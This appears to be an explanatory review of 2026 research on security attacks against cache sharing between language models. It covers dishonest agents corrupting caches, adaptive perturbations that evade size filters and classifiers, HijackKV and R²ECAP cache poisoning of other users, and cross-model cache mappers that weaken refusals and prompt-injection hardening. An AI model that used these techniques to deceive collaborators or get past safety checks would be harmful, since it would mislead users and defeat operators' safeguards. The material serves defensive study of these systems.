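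The coordinator used what the specialists sent. In a separate check, the researchers removed one specialist at a time. For 10 of the 21 puzzles that the team had solved using caches, at least one of these removals made the answer wrong.

Brito and Baquero then assumed that an attacker controls one specialist. They distinguish three levels of access:

- The attacker controls only what the specialist writes and argues for.
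- The attacker can also overwrite the specialist's cache, but can't calculate how the coordinator will respond.
- The attacker can overwrite the cache and has a copy of the coordinator's model, which makes it possible to calculate which changes will do the most damage.

In the attack experiments, the system solved 21 of the 65 puzzles when it was not attacked, one fewer than in the main comparison. The table shows how many it solved under each attack.

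| What the dishonest specialist did | Solved with caches | Solved after the verifier's check | Solved after a check on size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for a wrong answer | 15 | 13 | Not tested |
| Replaced its latent thoughts with random numbers | 0 | 10 | 22 |
| Made the numbers in its latent thoughts much larger | 0 | 9 | 25 |
| Reversed the sign of its latent thoughts | 23 | Not reported | Not reported |
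| Calculated a damaging change of normal size | 5 | Not reported | 5 |

A specialist that argued for a wrong answer had a moderate effect. The coordinator chose that answer in 27 puzzles, but the drop in solved puzzles from 21 to 15 could be due to chance ($p = 0.15$).

Corrupting the cache was far more damaging. The attacker changed only the entries for one specialist's latent thoughts and left those for its evidence intact, and the coordinator solved nothing. Reversing the sign of the same numbers did no harm, so the coordinator wasn't sensitive to every large change. The larger Qwen3-8B did somewhat better with random numbers, scoring 0.200 compared with 0.415 in the clean run, but it also fell to zero when the numbers were much larger.

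The verifier was little help because it read only the written statements. When a specialist argued for a wrong answer, the verifier rejected 33 of the 65 dishonest specialists and 89 of the 188 honest ones, which is barely better than chance. When the attacker corrupted the cache, the specialist's statement could remain plausible. Even without an attack, the verifier cut the number of solved puzzles from 22 to 20 and nearly doubled the estimated response time.

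### Filters that examine the cache

Brito and Baquero next tried a filter that examines the cache itself. It compares the size of the keys for latent thoughts across specialists and rejects at most one specialist, if its keys are unusually large. The filter caught every cache with random or enlarged numbers and rejected no honest specialist. The coordinator then solved 22 and 25 puzzles without the rejected specialist's evidence. The filter also caught the dishonest specialist in all 7,405 HotPotQA questions, for both types of corruption and both model sizes.

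These results depend on there being only one dishonest specialist. If there are two, a filter that can reject only one will leave the other in place, and letting it reject two would remove about half of the evidence. The researchers also chose the filter's threshold after examining the attacks, so it may perform worse in practice.

An attacker who knows about the filter can keep the numbers at a normal size. That alone was not enough to cause harm, since the model still solved 23 puzzles after random changes of normal size. The simpler attacks had worked because their numbers were too large. But an attacker with a copy of the model could search for a change of normal size that made the correct answer less likely. This cut solved puzzles from 21 to 5, and the filter detected none of the 65 altered caches. On 100 HotPotQA questions, the same approach cut the score from 0.470 to 0.160, and the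 filter again detected nothing.

The researchers also trained a classifier to recognise suspicious caches and remove the specialist it rated least trustworthy. This looked promising on 12 puzzles, and on all 65 it raised the number solved from 8 to 11 when the attacker ignored the classifier. When the attacker took the classifier into account, the classifier detected none of the altered caches, and the coordinator solved only 6 puzzles. It would have solved 7 if the same number of specialists had been removed at random.

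A filter that works well against simple attacks may therefore offer no protection against someone who can study it. Wang and colleagues' detector also relied on the size of internal states, so its high detection rates may be lower against such an attacker. Brito and Baquero got good results with a cryptographic signature that reveals changes made after a cache leaves its sender, but a dishonest sender can sign a harmful cache.

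### Couldn't the agent lie in writing?

A dishonest agent can already mislead its team by writing something false. If the coordinator would believe the written lie, exchanging caches may not add much risk.

Brito and Baquero ran text versions of their attacks, but the results can't show how well a text-based team withstands lies. Using text, the coordinator solved 15 of 65 puzzles when all the specialists were honest and 18 to 21, depending on the attack, when one was dishonest. The paper does not explain the improvement. Random sampling can't be the reason, because the model always chose its most likely next token. But with so few puzzles, small changes in wording might have altered several answers by accident.

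The objection holds for ordinary lying. The drop from 21 to 15 solved puzzles with caches is weak evidence, and there is no reliable text result to compare it with.

Corrupting a cache, by contrast, has no close equivalent in writing. The system still solved 19 and 20 puzzles under the text versions of the random and enlarged attacks, respectively, but none under the cache versions. A false statement also leaves a record that someone can later check against the evidence. A specialist that corrupts its cache can send a truthful statement with it, so the written record would give no reason to suspect that specialist.

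### What the attacker needs

The deliberate attacks in these experiments require write access to a cache or another internal state, except for those made through text, such as arguing for a wrong answer. Anyone who stores or transmits caches may have this access, and a sender can always write to its own cache. LatentMAS also requires every agent to use the same model, so a dishonest sender that runs its own agent has a copy of the coordinator's weights.

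In the strongest attack on Brito and Baquero's system, the attacker calculated a separate change for each puzzle, using the correct answer and the coordinator's own computation. Someone who holds only part of the evidence may not know the answer or what the other specialists have sent. When the researchers reused a change calculated for a neighbouring puzzle, the coordinator still solved 16 of the 65 puzzles. With a single change designed for all the puzzles, it solved 23. Both changes escaped the filter, but neither result was clearly worse than the 21 it solved without tampering.

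The attacked teams of agents also used small models, mostly Qwen3-4B, with some attacks repeated on models of up to 8 billion parameters. The adaptive attacks covered only 65 puzzles and 100 HotPotQA questions. No one tested a commercial service. The severe failures are therefore evidence of what can happen in systems of this design, but not of how often an attack would succeed against larger models in ordinary use. In July 2026, researchers began testing attackers who controlled no part of the system and could only submit text.

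## July to October 2026: Harmless text with a poisoned cache

These text-only attacks are possible because one passage can have many different caches, depending on the text the model processed before it. An attacker can submit harmful text followed by a harmless passage. If the service stores the passage's cache and later loads it for another user, that user's answer can change, even though their input contains nothing harmful.

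### How earlier text changes a passage's cache

A toy model shows the cause. Suppose each token is a single number, and a layer replaces it with the plain average of itself and the tokens before it. (Real models use a weighted average and add the result to the token's old vector, a step called a residual connection. The toy leaves out both.) Take a token with value 2. After a token with value 0 it becomes

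$$\frac{0 + 2}{2} = 1,$$

and after a token with value 4 it becomes

$$\frac{4 + 2}{2} = 3.$$

The first layer receives a 2 in both cases, so it stores the same key and value. The second layer computes its key and value from a 1 in one case and a 3 in the other. The token's text is the same, but its cache differs from the second layer onward. A residual connection would add the 2 to each of these inputs, giving 3 and 5, which still differ.

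The toy example also shows how a cache can reveal text it doesn't cover. Someone who knows that the token is 2 and finds a 3 in the second layer can work out that the previous token was 4, even if the cache has no entry for the 4.

Ikeda, Miyashita and Deguchi (2026), in *KV-Repurpose*, found a similar leak in a real model while building a caching system. They gave GPT-OSS-120B, a large open model from OpenAI, a person's name followed by a document, and stored only the document's part of the cache. They loaded that part into a new request that asked for the name without containing it. For 35 of 100 names, the model gave the right name in at least one of three attempts. When they made the cache from the document without a name, no names appeared.

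Nobody designed the text to make the name leak, but the stored part ended with a request to repeat the name, which probably made the leak more likely. Ordinary documents may therefore leak less.

### Why services reuse passages in new places

Prefix caching avoids this problem because it reuses a stored block only if all the preceding text is the same. In the toy example, the service would load the 3 only when the 2 again follows a 4.

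This rule makes many stored caches of retrieved documents useless, because the text before each document keeps changing. Ikeda and colleagues simulated 2,500 requests for long documents, most of which began with a different timestamp. With 30 gigabytes of storage, prefix caching could reuse 3.3% of the tokens, compared with 63.9% for position-independent reuse, which looks up a document by its own tokens alone.

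When a passage moves to a new place, the program must correct its stored keys, because they also encode each token's position. It can do this very quickly by rotating the keys. The rotation changes only the position, so the keys and values still reflect the text that used to come before the passage and are unaffected by the text that comes before it now.

Developers first treated this as an accuracy problem. *CacheBlend* (Yao, Ray and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks how many more World Cup goals Lionel Messi scored than Cristiano Ronaldo. One passage contains Messi's record and another Ronaldo's. When the model had processed the passages separately, it rambled and didn't answer correctly.

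Ikeda and colleagues scored answers from 0 to 1 by their overlap with the correct answer. On questions about a single research paper, reused caches and native inference both scored 0.42. On three sets of questions that require several documents, reusing caches lowered the scores from 0.71 to 0.60, from 0.80 to 0.50 and from 0.61 to 0.40.

CacheBlend reduces the loss by recomputing some of the stored entries. It computes an early layer afresh for the new prompt and compares the results with the stored entries. In the next layer, it recomputes only the tokens that differed most, and it narrows the selection further with each layer. This works because most tokens have only weak attention links to other passages. In tests by Yao and colleagues, only about 10 to 15% of tokens differed much more than the rest.

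Recomputing 15% of the tokens often takes no extra time, because the program can do it while loading the cache from disk. For a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and a prompt of about 4,000 tokens, recomputing took 3 milliseconds per layer and loading took 16. Compared with processing the whole prompt, CacheBlend cut the wait for the first token by a factor of 2.2 to 3.3, and quality scores fell by at most 0.03.

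Later work found larger losses. According to *From Prefix Cache to Fusion RAG Cache* (2026), recomputing 15% of the tokens raised Qwen2.5-7B only to the level of the smaller Qwen2.5-3B on two sets of questions. *CacheRepair* (2026) instead trains a separate network to predict a correction for every token in the document.

Selective recomputation gives limited protection against an attacker because it leaves most of the stored entries in place. The recomputed tokens also attend to the old entries, which can influence them again.

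### HijackKV: an attack on other users

Zhang and colleagues turned this weakness into an attack called HijackKV in July 2026. The attacker submits a text designed to distort later answers, followed by a widely used passage, such as a company's list of frequently asked questions. The service stores the passage's cache. When another user's prompt contains the same passage, the service may load the distorted cache. The attack works only if the service uses position-independent reuse and shares caches between users.

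The main tests used Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Qwen3-8B, three open models with 8 billion parameters each. The researchers took 200 questions from each of four sets, two on general knowledge and two on medicine, and chose a wrong answer to each question in advance. They assumed that the attacker had a copy of the model and that the victim's request loaded the poisoned cache.

The headline success rate of 94% matches the average rate at which answers changed in any way. The model gave the attacker's chosen answer about 90% of the time, averaged over the published results. When the server used CacheBlend's recomputation method, that rate ranged from 80 to 100%, depending on the model and the questions.

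In one comparison, carefully designed text in front of the passage produced the chosen answer every time. Ordinary misinformation did so in 23.5% of cases, a plain instruction did in 17.5%, and random text never did. Accidental contamination is therefore much less reliable than a deliberate attack, but misleading text can have an effect without being tuned to the model.

The researchers then tested Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA, one of the general sets, under different conditions. The table shows how often the model gave the attacker's chosen answer. The last column covers three ways of choosing which tokens to recompute.

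| Condition | No recomputation | With recomputation |
|---|---|---|
| Main test: 30% of the victim's context comes from the poisoned cache, and the server recomputes 10% of the reused tokens | 100% | 85–94% |
| Only 10% of the context comes from the poisoned cache | 81% | 53–71% |
| The server recomputes 50% of the reused tokens | Not applicable | 31–49% |
| 1,024 tokens of unrelated text precede the question | 63% | 48–58% |
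| 2,048 tokens of unrelated text precede the question | 48% | 46–48% |

The second row is what the paper calls a 10% hit rate, meaning that 10% of the victim's context came from the poisoned cache. The rate does not measure the chance that a victim would load that cache.

Rewording the victim's question made little difference, and the attack still succeeded 94% of the time. In a programming test, the attack spoiled 95.5% of the answers on average by making the model begin them with nonsense. This doesn't show that an attacker could make the model write particular code.

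The attack worked less well when the attacker had no copy of the target model. When the researchers prepared it on Llama-3.1-8B and used it against the much larger Llama-3.3-70B, it changed the answer in about 75% of cases but produced the attacker's chosen answer in only about 37%. Against two very small models, it rarely produced the chosen answer.

### Defences against HijackKV

Zhang and colleagues tested two existing defences that delete suspicious parts of a cache. One removes entries that receive little attention, and the other removes entries linked to parts of the model that respond to planted instructions. Even when the defences deleted half the cache, the model gave the attacker's answer 79% of the time. Compressing the cache to save memory was less effective, and the attack succeeded 97% of the time on average. Compression keeps the entries that influence the answer most, which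 include the poisoned ones.

Recomputing 80% of the reused tokens worked better, reducing the attack's success rate to between 11.5% and 13%, depending on how the server chose the tokens. But it required about 3.5 to 4 times as much computation as recomputing 20%, which loses much of the time that reuse was meant to save. Attackers who prepared for recomputation raised the success rate by up to 19 percentage points.

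The researchers propose two safeguards. The first recomputes the most influential entries and compresses the irrelevant ones, so that most of the cache comes from the current user's own prompt. The second recomputes entries as a test and rejects the cache if they differ too much from the stored ones.

The second safeguard needs a threshold that separates attacks from ordinary reuse, which may be hard to find. In the team's measurements, putting various texts in front of a passage changed its keys by about 50% and its values by about 25%, compared with having no text in front. Random changes of about 20% were enough to alter the model's output. A strict threshold could therefore reject most legitimate caches, while a loose one might let attacks through. The paper doesn't report testing this safeguard.

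### Reasoning that affects answers after deletion

In October 2026, Zhu, Jung and Szyller tested a related attack, R²ECAP, on systems that reuse a model's own earlier work (*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks via Reused KV Cache of Reasoning*). In log-augmented generation, a service stores the caches of past responses and loads the most relevant ones when it receives a new question, so that the model can build on problems it has already solved.

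The service keeps the cache of the final response and discards the reasoning before it. But the reasoning still influences the cached keys and values, because the model computed them with the reasoning in context. An attacker with only chat access can lead the system to reason towards a wrong answer and then have the response's cache stored for others to use.

Zhu and colleagues tested Gemma-2-9B, GLM-4-9B and Qwen2.5-7B on hard science questions (GPQA) and two sets of programming tasks (MBPP and BigCodeBench). On the programming tasks, an attack counted as successful only if the model's code ran and made a particular mistake, such as sorting a list in the wrong order. The ranges cover the three models.

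| Test set | Victim asks the attacker's question | Victim asks a different question |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 46–79% | 20–24% |
| MBPP | 40–71% | 37–46% |
| BigCodeBench | 61–77% | 16–28% |

The results for different questions are weaker evidence than they seem. GPQA questions have four options, so random guessing would pick the attacker's option 25% of the time, which is higher than the attack's success rate. The programming results are more convincing because a model is unlikely to make the attacker's particular mistake by chance. However, the researchers filled the store directly with poisoned entries and appear to have included no honest ones. A real store would also contain honest entries, which a victim's question might retrieve instead.

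They separately tested whether an attacker could produce suitable entries through conversation alone. This worked in 85 of 90 trials in a simple setting, but in only 24 of 90 in a setting that required an extra step.

When the victim asked the attacker's question, the new attack succeeded more often than HijackKV in eight of nine combinations of model and test set. HijackKV's success rates ranged from 2% to 68%, although Zhu and colleagues limited its computation. HijackKV's 94% average on question answering therefore doesn't hold for every task and model.

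### Does the deleted reasoning matter?

In these tests, the stored response contained the wrong answer or the faulty code, so a model could have copied the mistake from the response without any influence from the deleted reasoning. To check this, the researchers loaded two caches for the same response, one computed after the misleading reasoning and one computed without it. The first led to more wrong answers for every model and test set, with the largest differences on the programming tasks.

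A further test with Qwen2.5-7B removed the answer from the stored text. The researchers wrote pairs of reasoning texts that differed only in the answer they named. The same passage followed both texts and specified neither answer. The researchers transferred the difference between the two resulting caches into new runs and measured how likely the model was to give each answer. In 83 of 96 pairs, the model's preference shifted towards the answer named in the deleted reasoning. Some of the shifts were small, and the test measured probabilities instead of finished answers, but it shows that a cache can carry specific information that is missing from its text.

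Zhu and colleagues also ran the stored responses through a text filter, a 2023 classifier designed to detect planted instructions. It flagged only 1% of the responses, which isn't surprising because they didn't need to contain any instructions. A program that tested the stored code against the original task might have caught many of the errors, but the researchers didn't try this.

### Why a filter checks the wrong thing

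Let $S(x \mid p)$ be the cache of a passage $x$ that the model processed after some text $p$. Suppose a user's prompt contains the text $r$ followed by $x$, and a filter examines both. In native inference, the model would answer from $S(x \mid r)$, which depends only on text that the filter has checked. With position-independent reuse, it may instead answer from $S(x \mid p)$. The text $p$ then affects the answer, but it isn't in the prompt, and the service may no longer have a copy of it.

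A better filter for $x$ wouldn't solve this, because $x$ can be completely harmless. In HijackKV, $p$ is the attacker's text, and in the October attack it is the discarded reasoning.

The text $p$ existed when the model computed the cache, so a service could check it then. Zhu and colleagues recommend inspecting everything that contributes to a cache before storing it, including the prompt, the intermediate reasoning and the final response. This would require checking more text, and they did not test how well it works. Zhang and colleagues argue that text-level defences can't stop HijackKV. This is true of filters that check only the victim's request, but they tested only defences that act on the cache, so their results don't show whether a filter would catch the attacker's original request.

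A service can also control $p$ by processing each shared passage separately, alone or after a fixed prefix that contains no user input. Ikeda and colleagues chose this design after they saw the names leak. It requires an extra prefill the first time a passage appears, but it prevents users from influencing the cache by placing text before the passage. A filter that checks the passage and the fixed prefix has then checked all the text used to compute the cache. Zhang and colleagues agree that their attack applies less to systems that process passages independently.

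The same fix is less attractive for stored reasoning. Processing only the final response would remove the misleading influence, but it would probably also remove useful information from the reasoning, and keeping that information is one reason to reuse the cache.

Besides the preceding text, a lookup can also fail to check the configuration of the model that computed a cache. *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving* (2026) examined three programs that connect vLLM to shared cache stores. All three identified caches by their tokens and left out information such as the version of the model's weights or the adapter in use (a small set of extra weights that customises a model). A request could therefore load a cache that matched its text but came from a differently configured model.

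### Which services are exposed?

HijackKV can affect other people only if a service reuses cached passages regardless of what comes before them, stores caches taken from users' prompts, and shares those caches between users. Few public sources describe a commercial service that meets all three conditions.

Ordinary prefix caching is much more common. Ikeda and colleagues report that widely used serving programs mainly reuse exact prefixes. For example, Weights & Biases, a company that sells tools for AI developers, warns in its documentation that customers of its hosted models may share cached prefixes by default. The preceding text must still match, so HijackKV wouldn't work there.

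LMCache, which includes CacheBlend, is the clearest route to exposure. Its default engine uses prefix caching, and operators have to switch on CacheBlend's position-independent reuse, which LMCache's *CacheBlend* describes as reusing "any repeated text chunk". NVIDIA has integrated LMCache into Dynamo, and NVIDIA's *LMCache* also mentions reuse of text that is "not necessarily prefix". The University of Chicago, where CacheBlend was developed, names Red Hat, IBM, Google and CoreWeave as users of LMCache. That doesn't show that any of them has enabled position-independent reuse or shares such caches between customers.

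At least one company, Tensormesh, advertises the feature. Its customers can reuse stored caches for prefix and non-prefix matches, according to 01net's *LMCache enables AMD GPUs to overflow KV cache onto a multi-tier memory*. The announcement gives no details of how the company separates customers.

How a service first computes its caches matters just as much. *CacheRepair* describes systems that process each retrieved passage independently, which is the safer design. The original CacheBlend could also store caches that it computed while answering ordinary requests. LMCache's *Blending* covers an older mode that the project now advises against. It shows the program taking several passages from one long prompt and reusing them in a different order. The cache of every passage except the first could then contain traces of the passages before it.

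Separate caches for each tenant would stop one customer from poisoning another's answers. Operators have to set this up, since LMCache gives all requests without a salt the same default salt. Even then, employees who share a company's assistant would share a cache, so one could still affect a colleague's answers.

The attacker also has to submit a passage before it is cached, because the service would not store a second version of a popular passage it already holds. An unpopular passage is easier to poison but less likely to appear in anyone else's prompt. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the attack is most practical for moderately popular material, such as shared documents and code files. They did not measure how often it would succeed with real traffic, where the service also keeps deleting old caches to make room.

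Neither attack has been shown to work on a commercial service. Zhang and colleagues ran their own versions of the caching methods offline. Before publishing, they contacted the founders of a startup that sells position-independent reuse. Log-augmented generation is a research prototype.

The models were small, and most were old by late 2026. Zhu and colleagues used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, all first released in 2024. HijackKV was tested on only one model above 14 billion parameters, Llama-3.3-70B, also from 2024, and was much less precise on it. The attack success rates may therefore not hold for current commercial models. But the underlying leak also occurs in larger models, since the names that Ikeda and colleagues recovered came from one with more than 100 billion parameters.

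## November 2026: Caches translated from one model to another

HijackKV and R²ECAP both involve a single model, which computes a cache and later answers from it. Many services, however, switch between models during a conversation. A service might give routine questions to a small, cheap model and hand the conversation to a larger one when a question is hard. The larger model normally has to process the whole conversation again. In the second half of 2026, researchers published mappers that avoid this step by translating the first model's cache into one the second can use. The second model then answers a request it has never processed itself, and a study from November found that its safety training often works less well as a result.

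### How to fit a mapper

Two models' caches may differ in size, as those of OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B do, but they don't match even when the sizes are the same. Each model learns its own encoding of text, so the tenth number in one model's key may be unrelated to the tenth number in the other's. If the models have different numbers of layers, it is also unclear which layers correspond.

Even so, the caches of related models have a lot in common. *Cross-Model KV Cache Transfer in LLM Families* (Heo, Shafipour and colleagues, 2026) compared the caches of Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. A linear formula using one layer of the smaller model explained 56% of the variation in the larger model's keys and 32% of the variation in its values. Using several layers raised these figures to 79% and 65%.

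The team, from NVIDIA, built a mapper on this finding. The model that computes the cache is the source, and the model that answers from it is the target. Both models first process the same 500 passages from educational web pages. For each key-value head in each layer of the target, the mapper then predicts the target's keys from the source's:

$$\hat{K} = XW + b$$

Here $X$ holds the source's keys from the most informative layers, with one row per token, and $\hat{K}$ is the prediction. The team finds the weights $W$ by ridge regression, a standard statistical method that minimises the squared error while keeping the weights from growing too large. After subtracting the averages from $X$ and from the target's real keys $Y$, the solution is

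$$W = (X^{\top}X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^{\top} Y$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$, a small constant, is 0.01. The constant $b$ restores the averages. The mapper treats values in the same way.

Suppose a number in the source's cache is 1, 2 and 3 for three tokens, and the corresponding number in the target's cache is 5, 7 and 9. Subtracting each set's average gives $(-1, 0, 1)$ and $(-2, 0, 2)$, so $W = 4/2.01$, or about 1.99. For a new token with a source value of 4, the mapper predicts 10.98, close to the 11 that continues the pattern.

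Keys also encode positions, so the mapper first removes the source model's rotation and then applies the target model's rotation after mapping. Fitting takes about an hour on a machine with eight GPUs and leaves both models unchanged. The mapper is fitted only to approximate the target's own cache on ordinary web pages. Neither the passages nor the error measure relates to refusing harmful requests.

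### Accuracy and speed

Heo and colleagues tested the ridge mapper on six pairs of models, each with a smaller source and a larger target. On four pairs, the target kept 73 to 98% of the accuracy it had when it processed the text itself, averaged over five benchmarks. On the other two, it kept only 42 and 44%. These averages overstate how well the mapper works, because four of the benchmarks are multiple choice and can be partly answered by guessing. The results also varied widely between tasks. When Llama 3.1 8B was the source and 70B the target, the target kept 94% of its accuracy at choosing the likely end of a short description, but only 18% on GSM8K maths problems.

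The mapped cache's similarity to the target's own cache on the calibration passages did not predict which model pairs would work. Measuring how much the errors changed the output of the target's attention was a better guide, though still a rough one. A small average error can therefore do a lot of damage if it affects numbers the model relies on. Such an error could also disrupt refusals if it affects the numbers they depend on.

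The mapper was faster than a new prefill at every length the team measured. For a text of about 32,000 tokens, moving from Qwen3-14B to Qwen3-32B took 278 milliseconds with the mapper and 6,975 with a prefill.

*CacheBridge* (Qu, Lu et al., 2026) reports the opposite result for the same two models, run in SGLang and timed over the whole transfer, including delivering and loading the cache. The ridge mapper was slower than a prefill at every length tested, and took about 2.8 times as long at 8,000 tokens. In one run, the program spent 69% of the time waiting for data and confirmations. The paper's own system, also called CacheBridge, uses a smaller mapper and sends parts of the cache while it is still computing others. For a 32,000-token text, it cut the wait to about a sixth of the prefill time. Mappers can therefore save time in practice, but only with substantial engineering.

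### Translation between model families

The ridge mapper and CacheBridge work within a family of models that divide text into the same tokens. *Swarm Telepathy* (Alabdulkareem, Tenison et al., October 2026) presented SwaT, which also works between families. Its mapper is a small transformer (the type of network that language models use) with about 300 million parameters. SwaT matches the two models' tokens by the characters they cover. The mapper is trained first to produce a cache close to the target model's own, then to make the target give correct answers.

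The team tested ten pairs of models from different families on 17 benchmarks. The target's average score with a mapped cache ranged from 92 to 143% of its score with the text. The highest figures should be read with some caution because they are averages of ratios. On one group of tasks the ratio reached 254%, which is only possible if the target did poorly on its own. Some of the gain is real, since a cache from a stronger model can help a weaker one. SwaT was 6 to 20 times as fast as a new prefill, depending on the models and the length of the text. Targets scored 15 to 19 points higher with caches compressed to the length of a written summary than with the summary itself.

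In one experiment, a source model that can process images wrote a short caption for a picture. The researchers transferred only the caption's part of its cache to a model that can't process images, then asked that model questions about the picture. With Gemma 3 4B as the source and Granite 3.3 8B as the target, the target answered 41.6% correctly, compared with 21.1% when it received the caption as text. The caption's cache contained information about the picture that the caption left out, just as a passage's cache can contain traces of the text before it. A text filter that approved the caption would have missed that information.

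SwaT needs the source's text to align the tokens, so a service can still monitor that text. But Alabdulkareem and colleagues acknowledge that the cache may contain more than the text does.

### The design of the security study

*Latent-in-the-Middle* (Baser, Jain and colleagues, November 2026) tested how mappers affect safety training. It used three pairs of open chat models, each with a smaller source and a larger target: Qwen3-14B to Qwen3-32B, Llama-3.2-3B to Llama-3.1-8B, and Ministral 3 8B to Ministral 3 14B.

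For each pair, they fitted the ridge mapper, CacheBridge, SwaT and a version of the ridge mapper that uses small neural networks instead of linear formulas. They fitted each of these four types twice, once on educational web pages (the default in NVIDIA's work) and once on chat conversations, which gave 24 settings across the three pairs. They left out a fifth type, KV-Lingo, because its developers had published no code. According to *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* (2026), KV-Lingo starts from a linear fit and then trains the mapper to make the target's predictions match its native ones.

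The main test used 240 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The target answered each request twice, once in native inference and once from the mapped cache, and a classifier judged whether each answer was harmful. Because the comparison is paired, only requests with differing verdicts count as evidence. For example, if 30 answers became harmful and 10 became harmless, the statistical test would calculate how often chance alone would produce a split that uneven.

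Pairing matters because small technical changes also alter answers. Processing the requests with a different batch size changed about half of the answers but only 2 to 3% of the verdicts. A second automated judge, a newer model from Google, agreed with the classifier on 91% of the answers and confirmed 98% of the clearest differences.

### More harmful answers without an attacker

The first comparison involved no attack. The source was an ordinary chat model with its safety training intact, and the requests were plain. In 13 of the 24 settings, the target gave harmful answers significantly more often than in native inference. The largest rise, 24.6 percentage points, came from the Ministral pair with SwaT fitted on conversations.

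In seven of the 13 settings, the target also gave significantly more harmful answers than the source did on its own. The translation itself must have weakened refusal in those cases, because inheriting a lower refusal rate from the source could not alone make the target give more harmful answers than the source.

In four of the eight Llama settings, the share of harmful answers instead fell significantly, by up to 15.8 points. The target model still answered most safe requests that merely sound dangerous, so it hadn't started refusing everything. But only two of the four drops remained when the model sampled its words instead of always using the most likely one. An operator therefore can't predict from the method alone whether a mapper will make a model more or less safe.

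### A source model that has stopped refusing

In the second comparison, the researchers kept the mapper, the target and the requests the same but replaced the source with a publicly available copy that someone had altered to remove its refusals. Arditi and colleagues' work on the refusal direction made this alteration possible. An operator could end up using such a source by downloading a tampered model or by letting another company run the prefill.

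Harmful answers rose significantly in all 24 settings, by 16.3 to 45.4 points.

| Target | Harmful answers in native inference | Change with the ordinary source (points) | Change with the edited source (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 18.8% | −7.5 to +12.5 | +33.3 to +42.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.0% | −15.8 to +16.7 | +16.3 to +40.0 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 25.0% | +2.5 to +24.6 | +23.8 to +45.4 |

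On StrongREJECT, a set of 313 blunter requests, the target models natively gave harmful answers to at most 2.2% of requests. With the edited source model, those rates rose by 16.0 to 64.9 percentage points.

The source's cache apparently contains its tendency to comply, and the mapper passes this on to the target. Damage from inaccurate mapping is unlikely to explain these results, because with the same mapper, the rate of harmful answers was 16 to 48 points higher with the edited source than with the ordinary one. The mappers lowered the targets' scores by 3.0 to 14.4 points on MMLU and by up to 46 points on GSM8K, but those that lowered scores more didn't cause larger rises in harmful answers.

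The targets also remained useful enough that an ordinary quality test might not raise suspicion. With the edited source, Qwen3-32B scored 69.4% on MMLU and 76.8% on GSM8K, compared with 79.2% and 92.0% natively. An operator who already expected a mapper to reduce accuracy somewhat would have little reason to investigate.

An attacker who has a model that never refuses could ask it directly, so it isn't obvious what they gain. Baser and colleagues answer that the target is more capable, so its harmful answers may be more useful. This is plausible, but the study counts harmful answers without comparing their usefulness. The stronger reason for concern is that an operator may not know the source is unsafe. The operator may have tested the target carefully and be relying on it to refuse, and every user of the service would then have access to a model that refuses less.

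### Other ways to exploit a transfer

Baser and colleagues also studied attackers who don't control the source. Some attackers could only send text. They used published jailbreak templates, which worked better through a transfer than against the target alone. The largest rise for any single template across the 24 settings was 69.2 points. Other attackers could make a service switch models repeatedly, so that each transfer translated an already translated cache. This alone increased harmful answers in 16 of the 24 settings, by up to 38.8 points.

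The most powerful attacker had the weights of both models and the mapper, and could tune a prompt to the whole chain. In one Llama setting, this attack succeeded on 92.5% of requests, while a comparable attack on the target alone succeeded on 37.5%. The advantage was statistically significant in 11 of the 24 settings, and in four others the attack through the mapper did slightly worse.

The weaknesses also appear outside transfers from a smaller model to a larger one in the same family. When the larger model was the source, editing it increased harmful answers in all 24 settings. In transfers between families, SwaT led to more harmful answers in four of six tests, without any attacker.

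Mappers fitted on conversations usually led to larger rises from templates and repeated switching than mappers fitted on web pages. A chat service would naturally fit its mapper on conversations, so results from the default mappers may understate the risk there.

### Planted instructions and a hardened model

The study's most informative experiment concerns indirect prompt injection. Suppose an assistant's main agent, which is hardened against planted instructions, asks a cheaper agent to process a web page. If the cheaper agent returns a cache, the main agent writes its answer without processing the page itself.

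The researchers used Meta-SecAlign-8B as the main agent. Its developers started from Llama-3.1-8B, added a separate slot in the prompt for untrusted content, and trained the model to ignore instructions in that slot. The smaller agent was Llama-3.2-3B. In the main test, the researchers planted a harmless instruction in 208 tasks, in eight variants, and counted how often the main agent obeyed. In the second test, they planted an instruction to do a separate task, such as writing a program.

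| Model that processed the content | Model that answered | Obeyed in the main test | Obeyed in the second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign-8B | Meta-SecAlign-8B | 0.4% | 2.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, through the four default mappers | Meta-SecAlign-8B | 26.2–29.7% | 6.7–12.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, through SwaT fitted on conversations | Meta-SecAlign-8B | 44.2% | 17.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, without a mapper | Meta-SecAlign-8B | 31.9% | 19.7% |
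| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 34.7% | 24.8% |

The first three rows show that the protection mostly disappeared when another model processed the content, but the cause could be either the mapper's errors or the change of reader. The fourth row distinguishes between these causes. Meta-SecAlign-8B is a further-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B and can use its cache directly, so this test involved no translation. Using the cache directly did not harm the model's general abilities, yet Meta-SecAlign-8B obeyed 31.9% of the planted instructions.

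Judging by the last two rows and the first, hardening seems to have worked mainly by changing how the model encodes untrusted text, with a smaller effect on how it writes an answer from that encoding. Hardening lowered the obedience rate from 34.7% to 0.4%, a drop of 34.3 points. When the hardened model only wrote the answer, the rate was 2.8 points lower than the unhardened model's, so about 92% of the protection depended on the hardened model processing the content itself. The same calculation gives about 78% on the second test.

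With the neural-network mapper fitted on conversations, Meta-SecAlign-8B obeyed only 1.9% of the planted instructions in the main test. This low figure is misleading because, for one type of planted instruction, the model refused the entire request about half of the time or more, rather than ignoring the instruction and carrying on with the user's task.

An operator might try to fix the problem by fitting a new mapper to Meta-SecAlign-8B's own cache. The mappers in this experiment were fitted to reproduce the cache of the unhardened Llama-3.1-8B, so a new one might carry over more of the defence. Baser and colleagues expect that this wouldn't be enough. Their control doesn't settle the question, because it used no mapper and so can't show what a better one could learn to add.

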